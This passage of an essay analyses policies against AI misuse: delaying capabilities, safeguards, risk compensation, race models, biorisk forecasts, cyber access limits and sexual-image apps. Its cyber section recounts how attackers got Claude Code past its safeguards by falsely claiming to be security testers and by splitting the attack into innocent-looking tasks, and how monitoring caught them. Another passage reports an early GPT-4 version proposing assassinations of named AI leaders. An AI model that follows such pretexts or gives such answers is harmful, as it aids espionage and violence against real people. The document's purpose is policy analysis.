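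The delay is also usually temporary. Better algorithms and cheaper chips make a capability easier to build, even for developers who never saw the first company's model. Abstaining alone can therefore delay a capability but is unlikely to prevent it permanently, and the value of the delay depends on how people use the time.

### Keeping the capability scarce or using the delay

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hope to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities out of terrorists' hands for much longer. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating such AI somewhat like nuclear material. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would protect the weights of models that people could use for catastrophic attacks, and technical safeguards would stop those models from helping attackers. They argue that even rival states have an interest in this, because none of them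 wants terrorists to have weapons of mass destruction.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees with them in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that advanced AI could make terrible attacks easier, that some people would attempt such attacks, and that society is not ready. But she thinks that trying to prevent access indefinitely would fail and require ever more intrusive controls.

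Toner's reason is that a given AI capability takes less and less computing power to build. A government can monitor the most powerful systems by watching the largest computing centres. But to stop anyone from using AI to attack a power grid, it has to restrict a certain level of ability, and smaller and smaller computing centres can reach that level. Toner asks readers to imagine that making a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. Inspectors could start with mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

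Toner would instead use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time before a frontier capability becomes widely available. In her account, the buffer begins as soon as people can clearly forecast the capability. Developers can lengthen it by delaying wide availability, for example by keeping the newest models private for months or years, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at predicting what is coming. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported in 2025 that its models were close to doing so.

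The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long restrictions can last and what they are for. Toner, for instance, supports chip controls to limit who can build the largest computing clusters, but considers them useless against someone with eight chips in a basement. She also points out that many people who argue for nonproliferation really want a year or two of delay, which is close to her position.

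A nonproliferation regime could still be worthwhile if a few years were enough to get past the greatest danger, or if a capability stayed expensive for longer than Toner expects. Her argument is weakest on the second point, because the fall in costs she relies on could slow. But the current lag of a few months gives little support to a plan that needs decades.

In Toner's view, building a capability and giving it only to defenders can be better than not building it. Defenders can use a finished model to find weaknesses, and testers can see what attackers will soon be able to do. Suppose the company in the example lets defenders use the capability for the first four months, and their repairs stop 30% of all later attacks. Safeguards prevent 36 attacks early on, and the repairs prevent 60 of the remaining 200, even though every attacker switches. That makes 96 attacks prevented, compared with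 40 if the company doesn't build the capability and this doesn't delay the equivalents. Not building would prevent more attacks only if it delayed the equivalents past the middle of month 10.

### Whether defenders use the time

Anthropic tried this with its limited release of Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues write that the defenders with access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. According to a summary reproduced by Mediafax, a paper compared 13 large American firms in the programme with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month.

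The gain shrinks to about 40% when the 13 firms are compared with 26 large firms outside China, which probably resemble them more closely. Anthropic also chose the participants, who may have been unusually able to use the model. The paper counts flaws that firms disclosed, but people are protected only once the repair reaches their computers.

That last step can be slow enough to help attackers. Mozilla publishes the code for a Firefox security fix before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to work out attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A company that finds thousands of flaws with a restricted model and publishes the repairs may therefore also be informing attackers, unless it shortens the time that users wait for the update.

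Attackers and defenders also adapt at different speeds. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a dispute over whether open-weight models help defenders. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that they do, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right, because a technology company with skilled security staff can benefit from an open-weight model at once, while a hospital with old equipment mostly faces better-equipped attackers.

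Political disputes can also waste a buffer. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that the Five Eyes intelligence partners expected AI to accelerate cyber threats dramatically within months, but that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

By late October, security teams faced so many disclosures of serious flaws that people had started to call the month "Black October". Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has defended open models, saw this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he nevertheless reads reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign of "the system working", because more people are now repairing the internet. That reading is reasonable if the repairs catch up with the flaws, but overworked teams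 may not manage this before the next model arrives.

### Preparing society for capabilities that spread

Bernardi and colleagues make the general case for preparing. They argue that measures that change which capabilities exist or who gets them will become less practical as more people can afford to train advanced models. Governments would have to supervise smaller and smaller organisations, and perhaps eventually individual citizens. They also expect some developers to leave out safeguards to improve their products, and some countries to let them.

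They therefore recommend more adaptation to capabilities that have already spread. For example, a terrorist group might use AI to attack a power company. Better intrusion detection and agreements between countries to prosecute the attackers would make the attempt harder or riskier. Networks for sharing threat information would make it less likely to succeed. Spare equipment and rapid repair plans would limit the damage if it did.

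The replaceability objection largely doesn't apply to such measures, because they work no matter whose model the attackers used, as a backup generator does. They also don't restrict legitimate users, and they make it safer to publish weights. In the example, repairs stopped 30% of later attacks, whether or not the attackers had switched models.

However, the costs fall on the potential victims, including every hospital and water company. Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to controlling capabilities, not a substitute. Toner admits that her strategy might fail if AI advances very quickly, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The buffer would then be over before anyone noticed it had begun, and no company could withdraw the models.

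### Restraint by everyone

The replaceability objection applies to a company that acts alone. If every developer capable of building something agreed not to, or a law stopped them all, attackers would have no equivalent to switch to. In that case, shown in the last row of the table, abstaining averts 240 attacks instead of 40.

Joint safeguards would avert almost as many attacks as a joint ban. If all developers used safeguards that stopped 90% of attacks and none published the weights, they would avert 216 attacks instead of 36. In this example, persuading everyone to take part averts 180 more attacks if they use safeguards and 200 more if they abstain. Once everyone takes part, abstaining averts only 24 more attacks than using safeguards. The choice between joint safeguards and a joint ban depends on V, as it did for a single company, and on whether every developer would maintain good safeguards.

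An agreement has to include the developers who would otherwise replace the capability. At present, an American rule alone against publishing dangerous weights would not change the lag that Raschka measured, because the leading open-weight model is Chinese. Binding only the Chinese developers would leave attackers with an American model about three months older. A rule has to cover both countries' developers to set attackers back much further. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risk but, according to The Next Web, does not seem to cover open-weight models so far, and those are the models a blocked attacker would switch to.

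The number of developers who have to agree also grows with time. Only a few companies can build a capability when it first appears, and their computing centres are large and fairly easy to find. Several years later there may be dozens of developers, as happened with models on the scale of GPT-3. An agreement about the most advanced systems can keep applying to a small group, but a permanent ban on a particular capability would have to cover more developers each year. Governments that want such a ban therefore need to prepare for it to eventually stop working.

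## Whether better safeguards lead to more being built

The comparison between filtering a model and not building it assumed that the company would release the model with or without a filter. But a company may build a good filter so that it can release a model it would otherwise have kept back, in which case the filter does not reduce misuse.

The earlier filter stops 90% of misuse and 0.5% of legitimate use. Suppose a model's misuse would do 20 times as much harm as its legitimate use is worth (V = 20). If the company would have released the model anyway, the filter cuts the harm from 20 units to 2. If the company would have kept an unfiltered model in-house, where customers could not misuse it, the filter leads to 2 units of harm and 0.995 units of legitimate use. At V = 5, a release that depended on the filter would still do more good than harm (0.995 against 0.5). Good and harm are equal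 at V = 9.95, as before, but how much misuse the filter prevents now depends on what the company would have done without it.

### The dangerous valley

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes how a partial improvement in safety can leave society worse off. The improvement it discusses is in alignment, meaning how far a system acts as its developer intended. If alignment is very poor, even a selfish developer won't release the system, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. If alignment is very good, customers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with it. The "dangerous valley" lies between these, where the system is safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. A developer may release such a system even if it judges the risk correctly, because it keeps much of the gain and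 bears only part of the harm.

In a hypothetical example, a model would earn its developer 10 units and be worth another 20 to its users. Without safeguards, misuse would cause 200 units of harm. The developer would bear a tenth of any harm, through lawsuits and lost reputation.

| Harm stopped | Remaining harm | Developer's gain from release | Released? | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 10 − 20 = −10 | No | 0 |
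| 60% | 80 | 10 − 8 = 2 | Yes | 30 − 80 = −50 |
| 90% | 20 | 10 − 2 = 8 | Yes | 30 − 20 = 10 |

Safeguards that stop between 50% and 85% of harm leave society worse off. Engineers who stop improving them at 60% leave society 50 units worse off, even though the safeguards work as intended.

This mostly carries over to safeguards against misuse, since Guest and colleagues count refusing a malicious user as acting on the developer's wishes. But a badly aligned system is also a poor product, which gives the developer a second reason not to sell it, whereas a model that helps criminals as readily as everyone else may be an excellent product. If the developer in the example bore only 4% of the harm, it would release the model with no safeguards, and society would lose 170 units. There would be no valley, because every improvement in the safeguards would help. The valley therefore requires a developer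 that cares about misuse enough to hold back a dangerous model, but not enough to wait until the model is safe.

One remedy is to make developers pay for more of the harm. If this developer paid for a third of it, it would release the model exactly when the release benefited society. If it paid for more, it would hold back some models that were worth releasing. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, under which a regulator could block a release, and better security for model weights, so that fewer people can make the decision on their own. They add that the same problem can arise when a company decides whether to start or continue training. A company that expects to have decent filters by launch day may train a model it otherwise wouldn't have built, and thieves can steal the weights before the filters are ready.

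A developer can also release a model because it overestimates its safeguards. Guest and colleagues call this a false sense of security and imagine a model that refuses to advise terrorists on viruses but still advises them on other pathogens. In the example, a developer that believed its safeguards stopped 90% of the harm when they stopped only 60% would release the model even if it cared only about the public good.

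### The bad principal

The other problem Guest and colleagues raise concerns the principal, the person or organisation a system acts for. If a totalitarian government runs a system for mass surveillance, making the system more obedient helps the government oppress people. It also lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt the government itself, a risk that might otherwise have made it hesitate to use the system.

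This problem does not arise when customers misuse a model. The principal is then the developer, who doesn't want the misuse, so a model that is more obedient to the developer refuses more of it. A filter that keeps customers from getting malware does not make the model more useful to a malicious owner, but it doesn't stop him either, because he can switch it off.

However, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can become its principal by retraining it to serve them. Training a model to follow instructions also isn't a safeguard by itself. Guest and colleagues recount that OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible before training it to be harmless. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, that version suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them.

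A safeguard offers no protection from an owner who controls it, so the useful measures against a malicious owner are those that determine who can build or obtain a powerful model. Guest and colleagues suggest denying malicious groups licences and large computing clusters, and considering limits on publishing the weights of the most powerful models. They also recommend punishing misuse and preparing society for it.

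### More users and more powerful models

People often respond to a safer system by using it less carefully, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* holds that compensation usually reduces the benefit of measures such as seat belts and bicycle helmets without eliminating it.

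An AI company can respond to better safeguards by letting more people use a model. Suppose 10,000 vetted users cause 100 units of harm a year, or 0.01 each. New safeguards cut the harm per user by 80%, to 0.002, and the company then opens access to 100,000 people. Total harm doubles to 200 units. With an 80% cut, total harm rises whenever the number of users grows more than fivefold. The real result could be worse, because unvetted users may be more likely to misuse the model.

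But more people also benefit from the model. If each user gets 0.03 units of value, the net benefit rises from 200 units to 2,800 while the harm doubles. Risk compensation can therefore be reasonable, though the people who suffer the extra harm may not be the ones who get the extra benefit.

The company can also release a more powerful model. Phil Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training on human feedback, which makes models more reliable, may have made some developers comfortable releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous ones. Trammell analyses a single developer with no competitors. In his simplest case, the developer maximises

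e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The first factor is the chance of avoiding a disaster, which falls as capability (C) rises, but more slowly if there has been more safety work (S). The second factor is the benefit if all goes well, where k is how much better it is to do without the system than to suffer the disaster. The developer's best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is less than k. If k is zero, the developer responds to more safety work by adding just enough capability to keep the chance of disaster the same. If k is positive, safety work can make a disaster more likely. The values below assume that k is 1 and that capability cannot rise above 3.

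| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 3 | 31% |
| 30 | 3 | 10% |

Trammell gives aeroplanes as a real example of this pattern. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight, because airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly.

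In a comment on *Notes on risk compensation*, a reader objects that all this requires "meaningful restraint", with developers holding back a lot because of safety, and the reader did not think they were. If developers are already going as fast as they can, safety work simply helps, as in the last rows of the table. The claim that they aren't holding back much is harder to defend after 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic delayed models and restricted hacking features. A developer that releases models with weak safeguards has less caution to relax, so better safeguards most clearly do good at the least careful companies.

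### Safety work in a race

Competition gives developers another reason to turn extra safety into extra capability. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two rival states racing to use a dangerous technology. Each state gradually learns more about the technology, and at every step it can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race, but it is also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states and is worse than losing. A state with full knowledge can use the technology safely.

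In one of their examples, the states are only mildly hostile and one is ahead. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, both states use it throughout the race. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the other catches up, both use the weaker version. So cutting the risk per use from 21% to 16% can make a disaster more likely overall, because the states start using the powerful version instead of waiting. A further cut to 10% reduces the overall risk, since both states are already using it.

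According to the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, safety work can backfire only if competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. Backfiring is less likely between bitter enemies, who will tolerate more risk to avoid losing and so may already be using those technologies.

The disasters in this model include terrorists getting hold of a weapon, so it covers some misuse. But the states in it hold back only because a disaster would hurt them too. Fraud and fake sexual images mostly hurt people other than the companies building AI, so companies that expect only that kind of harm have little reason to hold back. The model therefore gives little reason to fear that safeguards against fraud would backfire.

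In a related model by Trager and four colleagues, companies choose between safety and performance, and they may give up all the safety gained from a breakthrough to improve performance. Total risk rises only if the breakthrough helps at every level of performance and the winner is determined by a particular formula. Modeling Cooperation, which built a web version of the model, calls both assumptions restrictive and the result highly unlikely in practice. In Stafford and colleagues' model, better safety raises total risk more easily, probably in part because states choose among a few distinct versions, so a small change in safety can change their behaviour a lot.

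Spending more on safety may not reduce the risk of disaster if spending on performance also rises. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model competitors who divide their computing between safety and performance. Let α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to computing, and θ how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When the competitors are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β. For example, with α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, a developer that quadruples its computing for both multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by 4^(0.5 − 0.75), or about 0.71. In the model, subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals also often reduces safety. A very large subsidy improves safety, because the rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can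 concentrate on safety.

Safety work can still reduce risk considerably in a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring each laboratory to spend 25% of its computing on safety, instead of 5%, lowers the chance to 53.6%, while a common rule on how much computing goes to capability research lowers it to 4.1%. The numbers are illustrative, and the catastrophe is loss of control over AI, not misuse. In this model, the White House Accord would not slow the race because it audits safety but sets no limit on speed.

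### When safety work leads to less being released

Safety work also includes testing, and a company can hardly justify shelving an expensive model without evidence that it is dangerous. Guest and colleagues note that worrying test results might mean a developer should not deploy a system or develop it further. OpenAI's internal tests gave it such a reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

Whether testing leads to more releases or fewer depends on what the company would do without it. Suppose there are ten finished models, of which eight would each do 20 units of good and two would each do 100 units of net harm, and nobody can tell them apart without a test. A reckless company would release all ten and do a net 40 units of harm, while a cautious one would release none. If both companies used a test that catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others, and released every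 model that passed and no others, each would release 7.4 models on average and do a net 124 units of good (7.2 × 20 − 0.2 × 100). The test would reduce the reckless company's releases and increase the cautious one's, and society would be better off in both cases.

Good safeguards can also make strict rules easier to adopt. In the example of the dangerous valley, a regulator would want to require safeguards that stop at least 85% of the harm. If the best available ones stop 60%, the rule bans the model, and the developer would lose 2 units of profit, which gives it a reason to oppose the rule. If engineers find a cheap way to stop 90%, the developer can comply and still earn 8 units, and a competitor can no longer claim that compliance is impossible. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes lost usefulness as one important predictor of whether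 a measure is politically feasible, though perhaps not the main one.

A rule can also limit how much of a safety gain a company turns into growth. If the company with 10,000 vetted users had been required to keep total harm at or below 100 units, it could have accepted only 50,000 users under its improved safeguards, not 100,000. The public would have got five times the benefit with no additional harm.

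In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates how the productivity of safety research affects whether developers can meet a strict cap on the monthly risk of losing control of AI, and how much value the cap sacrifices. A rival's progress limits development to 30 months, and researchers must reduce the danger of the final model by a factor of 57 to meet the cap. At the productivity Gan assumes, this takes at least 17.2 months even with all computing devoted to safety, so the cap is feasible. If safety research were half as productive, it would take at least 34.4 months, and the regulator would have to relax either the cap or the deadline. Better research also reduces how much customers lose under the cap. At the assumed productivity, the smallest loss under one type of policy is 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services, while a policy designed to work with much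 weaker research loses 13%.

Gan points out that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Safeguards against misuse are easier to measure, since testers can count successful attacks and engineers can measure the extra computing. Anthropic's newest classifiers, for example, add very little to the cost of running a model. A government that wanted to require that standard of protection on hosted models would now face a weaker objection about cost than in 2025.

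### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

There is little direct evidence from these two years about which effect is larger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Players responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. This supports the assumption that competition makes people take risks they would otherwise avoid, but it doesn't establish how a real company responds when its safeguards improve.

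OpenAI released the first of its two Astra models after strengthening its safeguards and withheld the second after testing it. These decisions fit both accounts, but nobody outside the company knows whether OpenAI would have withheld the first model if the safeguards had been worse, or released the second if the tests had been less thorough.

A better test would be to track companies after a safeguard becomes stronger or cheaper, and record whether they give more people access to restricted features and how much misuse and additional legitimate use follow. The large drop in the computing power needed to run Anthropic's classifiers would be a good case to study, but researchers would need the company's figures on access and misuse from before and after the change.

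## Biological, cyber and sexual-image misuse compared

Evidence about one kind of misuse rarely applies to another. A developer may lose little by leaving dangerous virology out of a model, but it can't remove the ability to write phishing emails without also removing the ability to write ordinary ones.

1. Can developers separate the harmful capability from useful ones? If so, not building it costs little.
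2. Can a provider recognise harmful requests? If so, a filter can stop most of the harm without blocking many legitimate users.
3. Can other people stop or repair the harm later? If so, measures taken by the AI company have less left to prevent.
4. Do unprotected substitutes exist? If so, a blocked attacker can switch to one.

### What forecasters expect in biology

The main fear about biological misuse is that an AI assistant will help someone make and release a dangerous pathogen. No such attack has happened, and experts still disagree about how worried to be (Transformer, *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*). Estimates of the risk therefore come largely from surveys.

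*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. That increase of 1.2 percentage points would mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

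Most of the experts expected AI to reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the risk had risen fivefold before the study came out. Experts who thought the capability was at least five years away may have imagined it arriving alongside other advances, though, so 1.5% is a shaky estimate of the risk in 2025.

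The survey asked about protections in a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.25%, or 0.4% if developers had to keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and major economies required DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders.

The 0.4% is for both protections together, so we can't use it to work out how much model safeguards or DNA screening would achieve alone. Together they cut the added risk from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1. If they were equally effective and failed independently, each alone would remove about two-thirds of the added risk, but nobody has shown that either assumption holds. None of these protections is an upstream development decision. Keeping the weights private is a release decision, and DNA screening is done by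 companies outside the AI industry.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* separately estimates the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. It puts this risk at 0.1% a year. The risk would rise to perhaps 0.6% if AI increased the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and if a study of attack planning also found a significant effect. GovAI equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of roughly two million deaths per epidemic. It calls all the forecasts highly uncertain.

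### A trial with novices in a laboratory

These forecasts depend on how much a model helps someone doing hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce is not known to cause disease. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

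Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on individual tasks. For example, 69% of them grew human cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The models often produced incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

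So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. The researchers also provided the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain, and the models are now more than a year old. The participants may not have got the most out of the models either. In a study without laboratory work, Scale AI found that the best model alone often did better than non-experts using models.

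The trial switched off the classifiers, so it indicates how much harm they could have prevented. Among untrained people using mid-2025 models, that seems to be little, and leaving the biology out of those models could not have prevented much more. The case for either measure therefore depends mainly on newer models and on people who already have some skill.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results came out. The respondents included experts in biosecurity and virology, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median respondent expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to complete the core tasks. The virologists' median predictions, 40% and 30%, were the least accurate.

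Of the 65 who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These estimates include laboratory accidents, so only part of the risk is misuse. The respondents' median estimate was 0.7% if a future trial were to find that 25% succeed with AI and 5% without. A fivefold improvement in laboratory skill would therefore only about double the risk, so they apparently think that an attacker faces other serious obstacles.

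The respondents disagreed with each other far more than they revised their views. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Someone with an estimate at the bottom of that range will see little reason to restrict a useful biology model, while someone at the top may favour strict limits even if they greatly hinder researchers. When the Value Ratio is this uncertain, the high estimates dominate its average, so a modest fall in the median does little to resolve the disagreement over limits.

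### Screening orders for DNA

For biological misuse, someone who gets past an AI model's safeguards still needs materials. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, uses the term "societal safeguards" for protections outside the model and its immediate surroundings, such as supply chain controls. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one such safeguard.

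*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes two checks made by companies that sell synthetic DNA. The company compares the ordered sequence with databases of regulated pathogens and, if it finds a match, checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. An AI provider that receives a question about a virus has to guess who is asking, but the DNA company knows what the customer wants to buy and can contact the customer's institution before shipping the order.

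Many companies still don't do both checks, partly because of the cost. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, screening in the United States remained largely voluntary for decades, even after a commercial supplier sold someone a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 without adequate vetting. The Biden administration then made federal funding depend on buying from companies that comply with its screening framework, and an executive order from President Trump emphasized enforcement more. The 0.4% forecast was for legally required screening across major economies, so voluntary screening would probably achieve less.

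AI can also weaken DNA screening. Design software can propose a protein that resembles a dangerous one in shape and properties but has a very different sequence, so a comparison with known pathogens may miss it. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that researchers have confirmed in the laboratory that some of these redesigned proteins work, but have not yet confirmed this for the rest. Still, a skilled group with good design software might get around both the chatbot restrictions and the DNA screening, so the two protections might not fail independently.

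### Narrow design tools

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) argues that language models mainly make existing knowledge easier to use, while specialised biological design tools could let skilled people make something worse than they otherwise could. This distinction may be getting weaker. Design tools normally take deep expertise to use well, but RAND warns that AI agents able to operate them could reduce the expertise required.

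The best-known example of a narrow tool producing dangerous output is a 2021 experiment in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues got their own company's drug-design software to propose nerve agents. They ran the experiment for a Swiss conference on threats from new technology and made none of the molecules.

Leaving out the dangerous capability would have damaged the product, because the software has to recognise poisons to help chemists avoid them. A request filter would not have helped either, since the people who changed the software also owned it. The remaining safeguards apply when someone tries to make the molecule, because suppliers and governments can restrict the necessary chemicals. DNA screening doesn't help here because the products are chemicals.

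Only a handful of biological design tools have any safeguards, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. Filtering viral data out of their training can help, but fine-tuning on public sequences can restore much of the lost capability. Keeping dangerous virology out of a general assistant therefore protects more against novices than against trained biologists who can use the specialised tools.

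### Attack and defence in cybersecurity

Attackers and defenders of software begin with the same work. A defender reads a program, looks for a case the programmer forgot, and often writes a small attack to confirm that the flaw is real. Without that attack, she may not know which of several hundred suspected flaws to fix first, or whether her repair works. An attacker follows the same steps but doesn't write the repair. They differ in whether they have the system owner's permission, which can't be determined from the code.

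This is why developers have trouble leaving hacking skill out of a model that programs well, and why filters have trouble judging individual requests. In 2026, the leading companies increasingly decided which customers to give access to instead. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. A company that knows its customer is a bank's security team does not have to infer this from the wording of a question.

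Restricted access keeps much of the capability's value for defence, but only approved defenders benefit. A hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may need help more than a large technology firm does, but is less likely to be invited. The company could admit more defenders, but each one added gives attackers another chance to steal a password. The benefit of restricting access is also temporary when open-weight models follow within months, as GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview.

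### What monitoring caught in 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that shows what monitoring can add. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers told the model it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security firm and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work.

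Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations. By then the attackers had broken into a small number of their targets. Monitoring let Anthropic recognise a pattern that was hard to see in any one request, but only after some of the harm had occurred. Stopping the attackers may still have protected the remaining targets.

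This is Anthropic's own account, and some security researchers complained that it contained too little technical detail for others to check. Detecting one campaign also doesn't show how many went unnoticed. A company whose monitoring catches half of such campaigns could publish the same kind of success story as one whose monitoring catches nearly all of them.

The attackers' false claim to work for a security firm is a reason to vet customers. A model has no good way to check such a claim, but a company can check it before giving access. An intelligence service could still break into a vetted customer's account, but that is harder than lying to a model.

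Defenders can often limit the damage after a hack by repairing the software, changing passwords or restoring files from backups. For ordinary cybercrime, these later defences may do more than any restriction on models. They are less reassuring for espionage and attacks on essential services, because a foreign government still knows the secrets it stole, and a hospital whose computers fail for a week can't go back and treat the patients it turned away.

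### Why phishing is different

The espionage campaign eventually looked suspicious, since few programmers have an innocent reason to probe thirty organisations' networks. Phishing is much harder for a provider to notice because, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, a harmful email can have the same text as a legitimate one. Someone who asks for fifty versions of an email about an unpaid invoice could be a fraudster or work in an accounts department with many suppliers.

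Fred Heiding and colleagues tested phishing emails on 101 people in a 2024 experiment. Of those who received personalised messages written by AI, 54% clicked on the link, the same share as for messages written by human experts. In a control group that received generic phishing emails, 12% clicked. AI therefore makes good phishing much cheaper, but skilled fraudsters could already write emails that work as well. In the same study, a language model detected more than 90% of phishing emails, with few false alarms.

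A developer can't remove a model's ability to write phishing emails without removing its ability to write good emails, and even a fairly old open-weight model can write a good email. A filter on the developer's service would have to block many ordinary requests to stop a substantial share of phishing. AI developers' decisions about what to build and how to safeguard it therefore have little influence over phishing. Email providers and banks are better placed to stop it because they see more of the context.

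### Undressing applications and general image models

Sexual-image misuse differs from biological and cyber misuse because some products exist only for it. An "undressing" application takes an ordinary photo of a clothed person and produces a fake nude. Not building one loses almost no legitimate use, so the case for leaving the capability out is very strong. But its developer is selling the misuse and doesn't want to prevent it, so app stores, payment companies or legislators have to make the decision instead.

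A general image model has many legitimate uses, including advertising, film and medical illustration. Its developer can remove sexual pictures from the training data, but this can make the model less useful. When Stability AI removed them for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, users complained that the model drew people badly, and the company loosened the filter in the next version two weeks later. Anyone who disliked the filtered model could also keep using the earlier one, which was already available to download.

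Sexual-image misuse is easier to block on a hosted image model than hacking misuse is to block. The provider can look for requests to undress somebody in an uploaded photo, then check the finished picture before the user sees it. Neither check can establish whether the person in the photo agreed, but the provider can refuse all sexual edits to photos of real people and lose very little that its customers value.

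Harm can spread quickly when such safeguards are missing or weak, as it did with Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI introduced a picture-editing feature in late December 2025. iKNOW Politics describes an avalanche of sexualised fakes of women and girls, which users created and shared directly on the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

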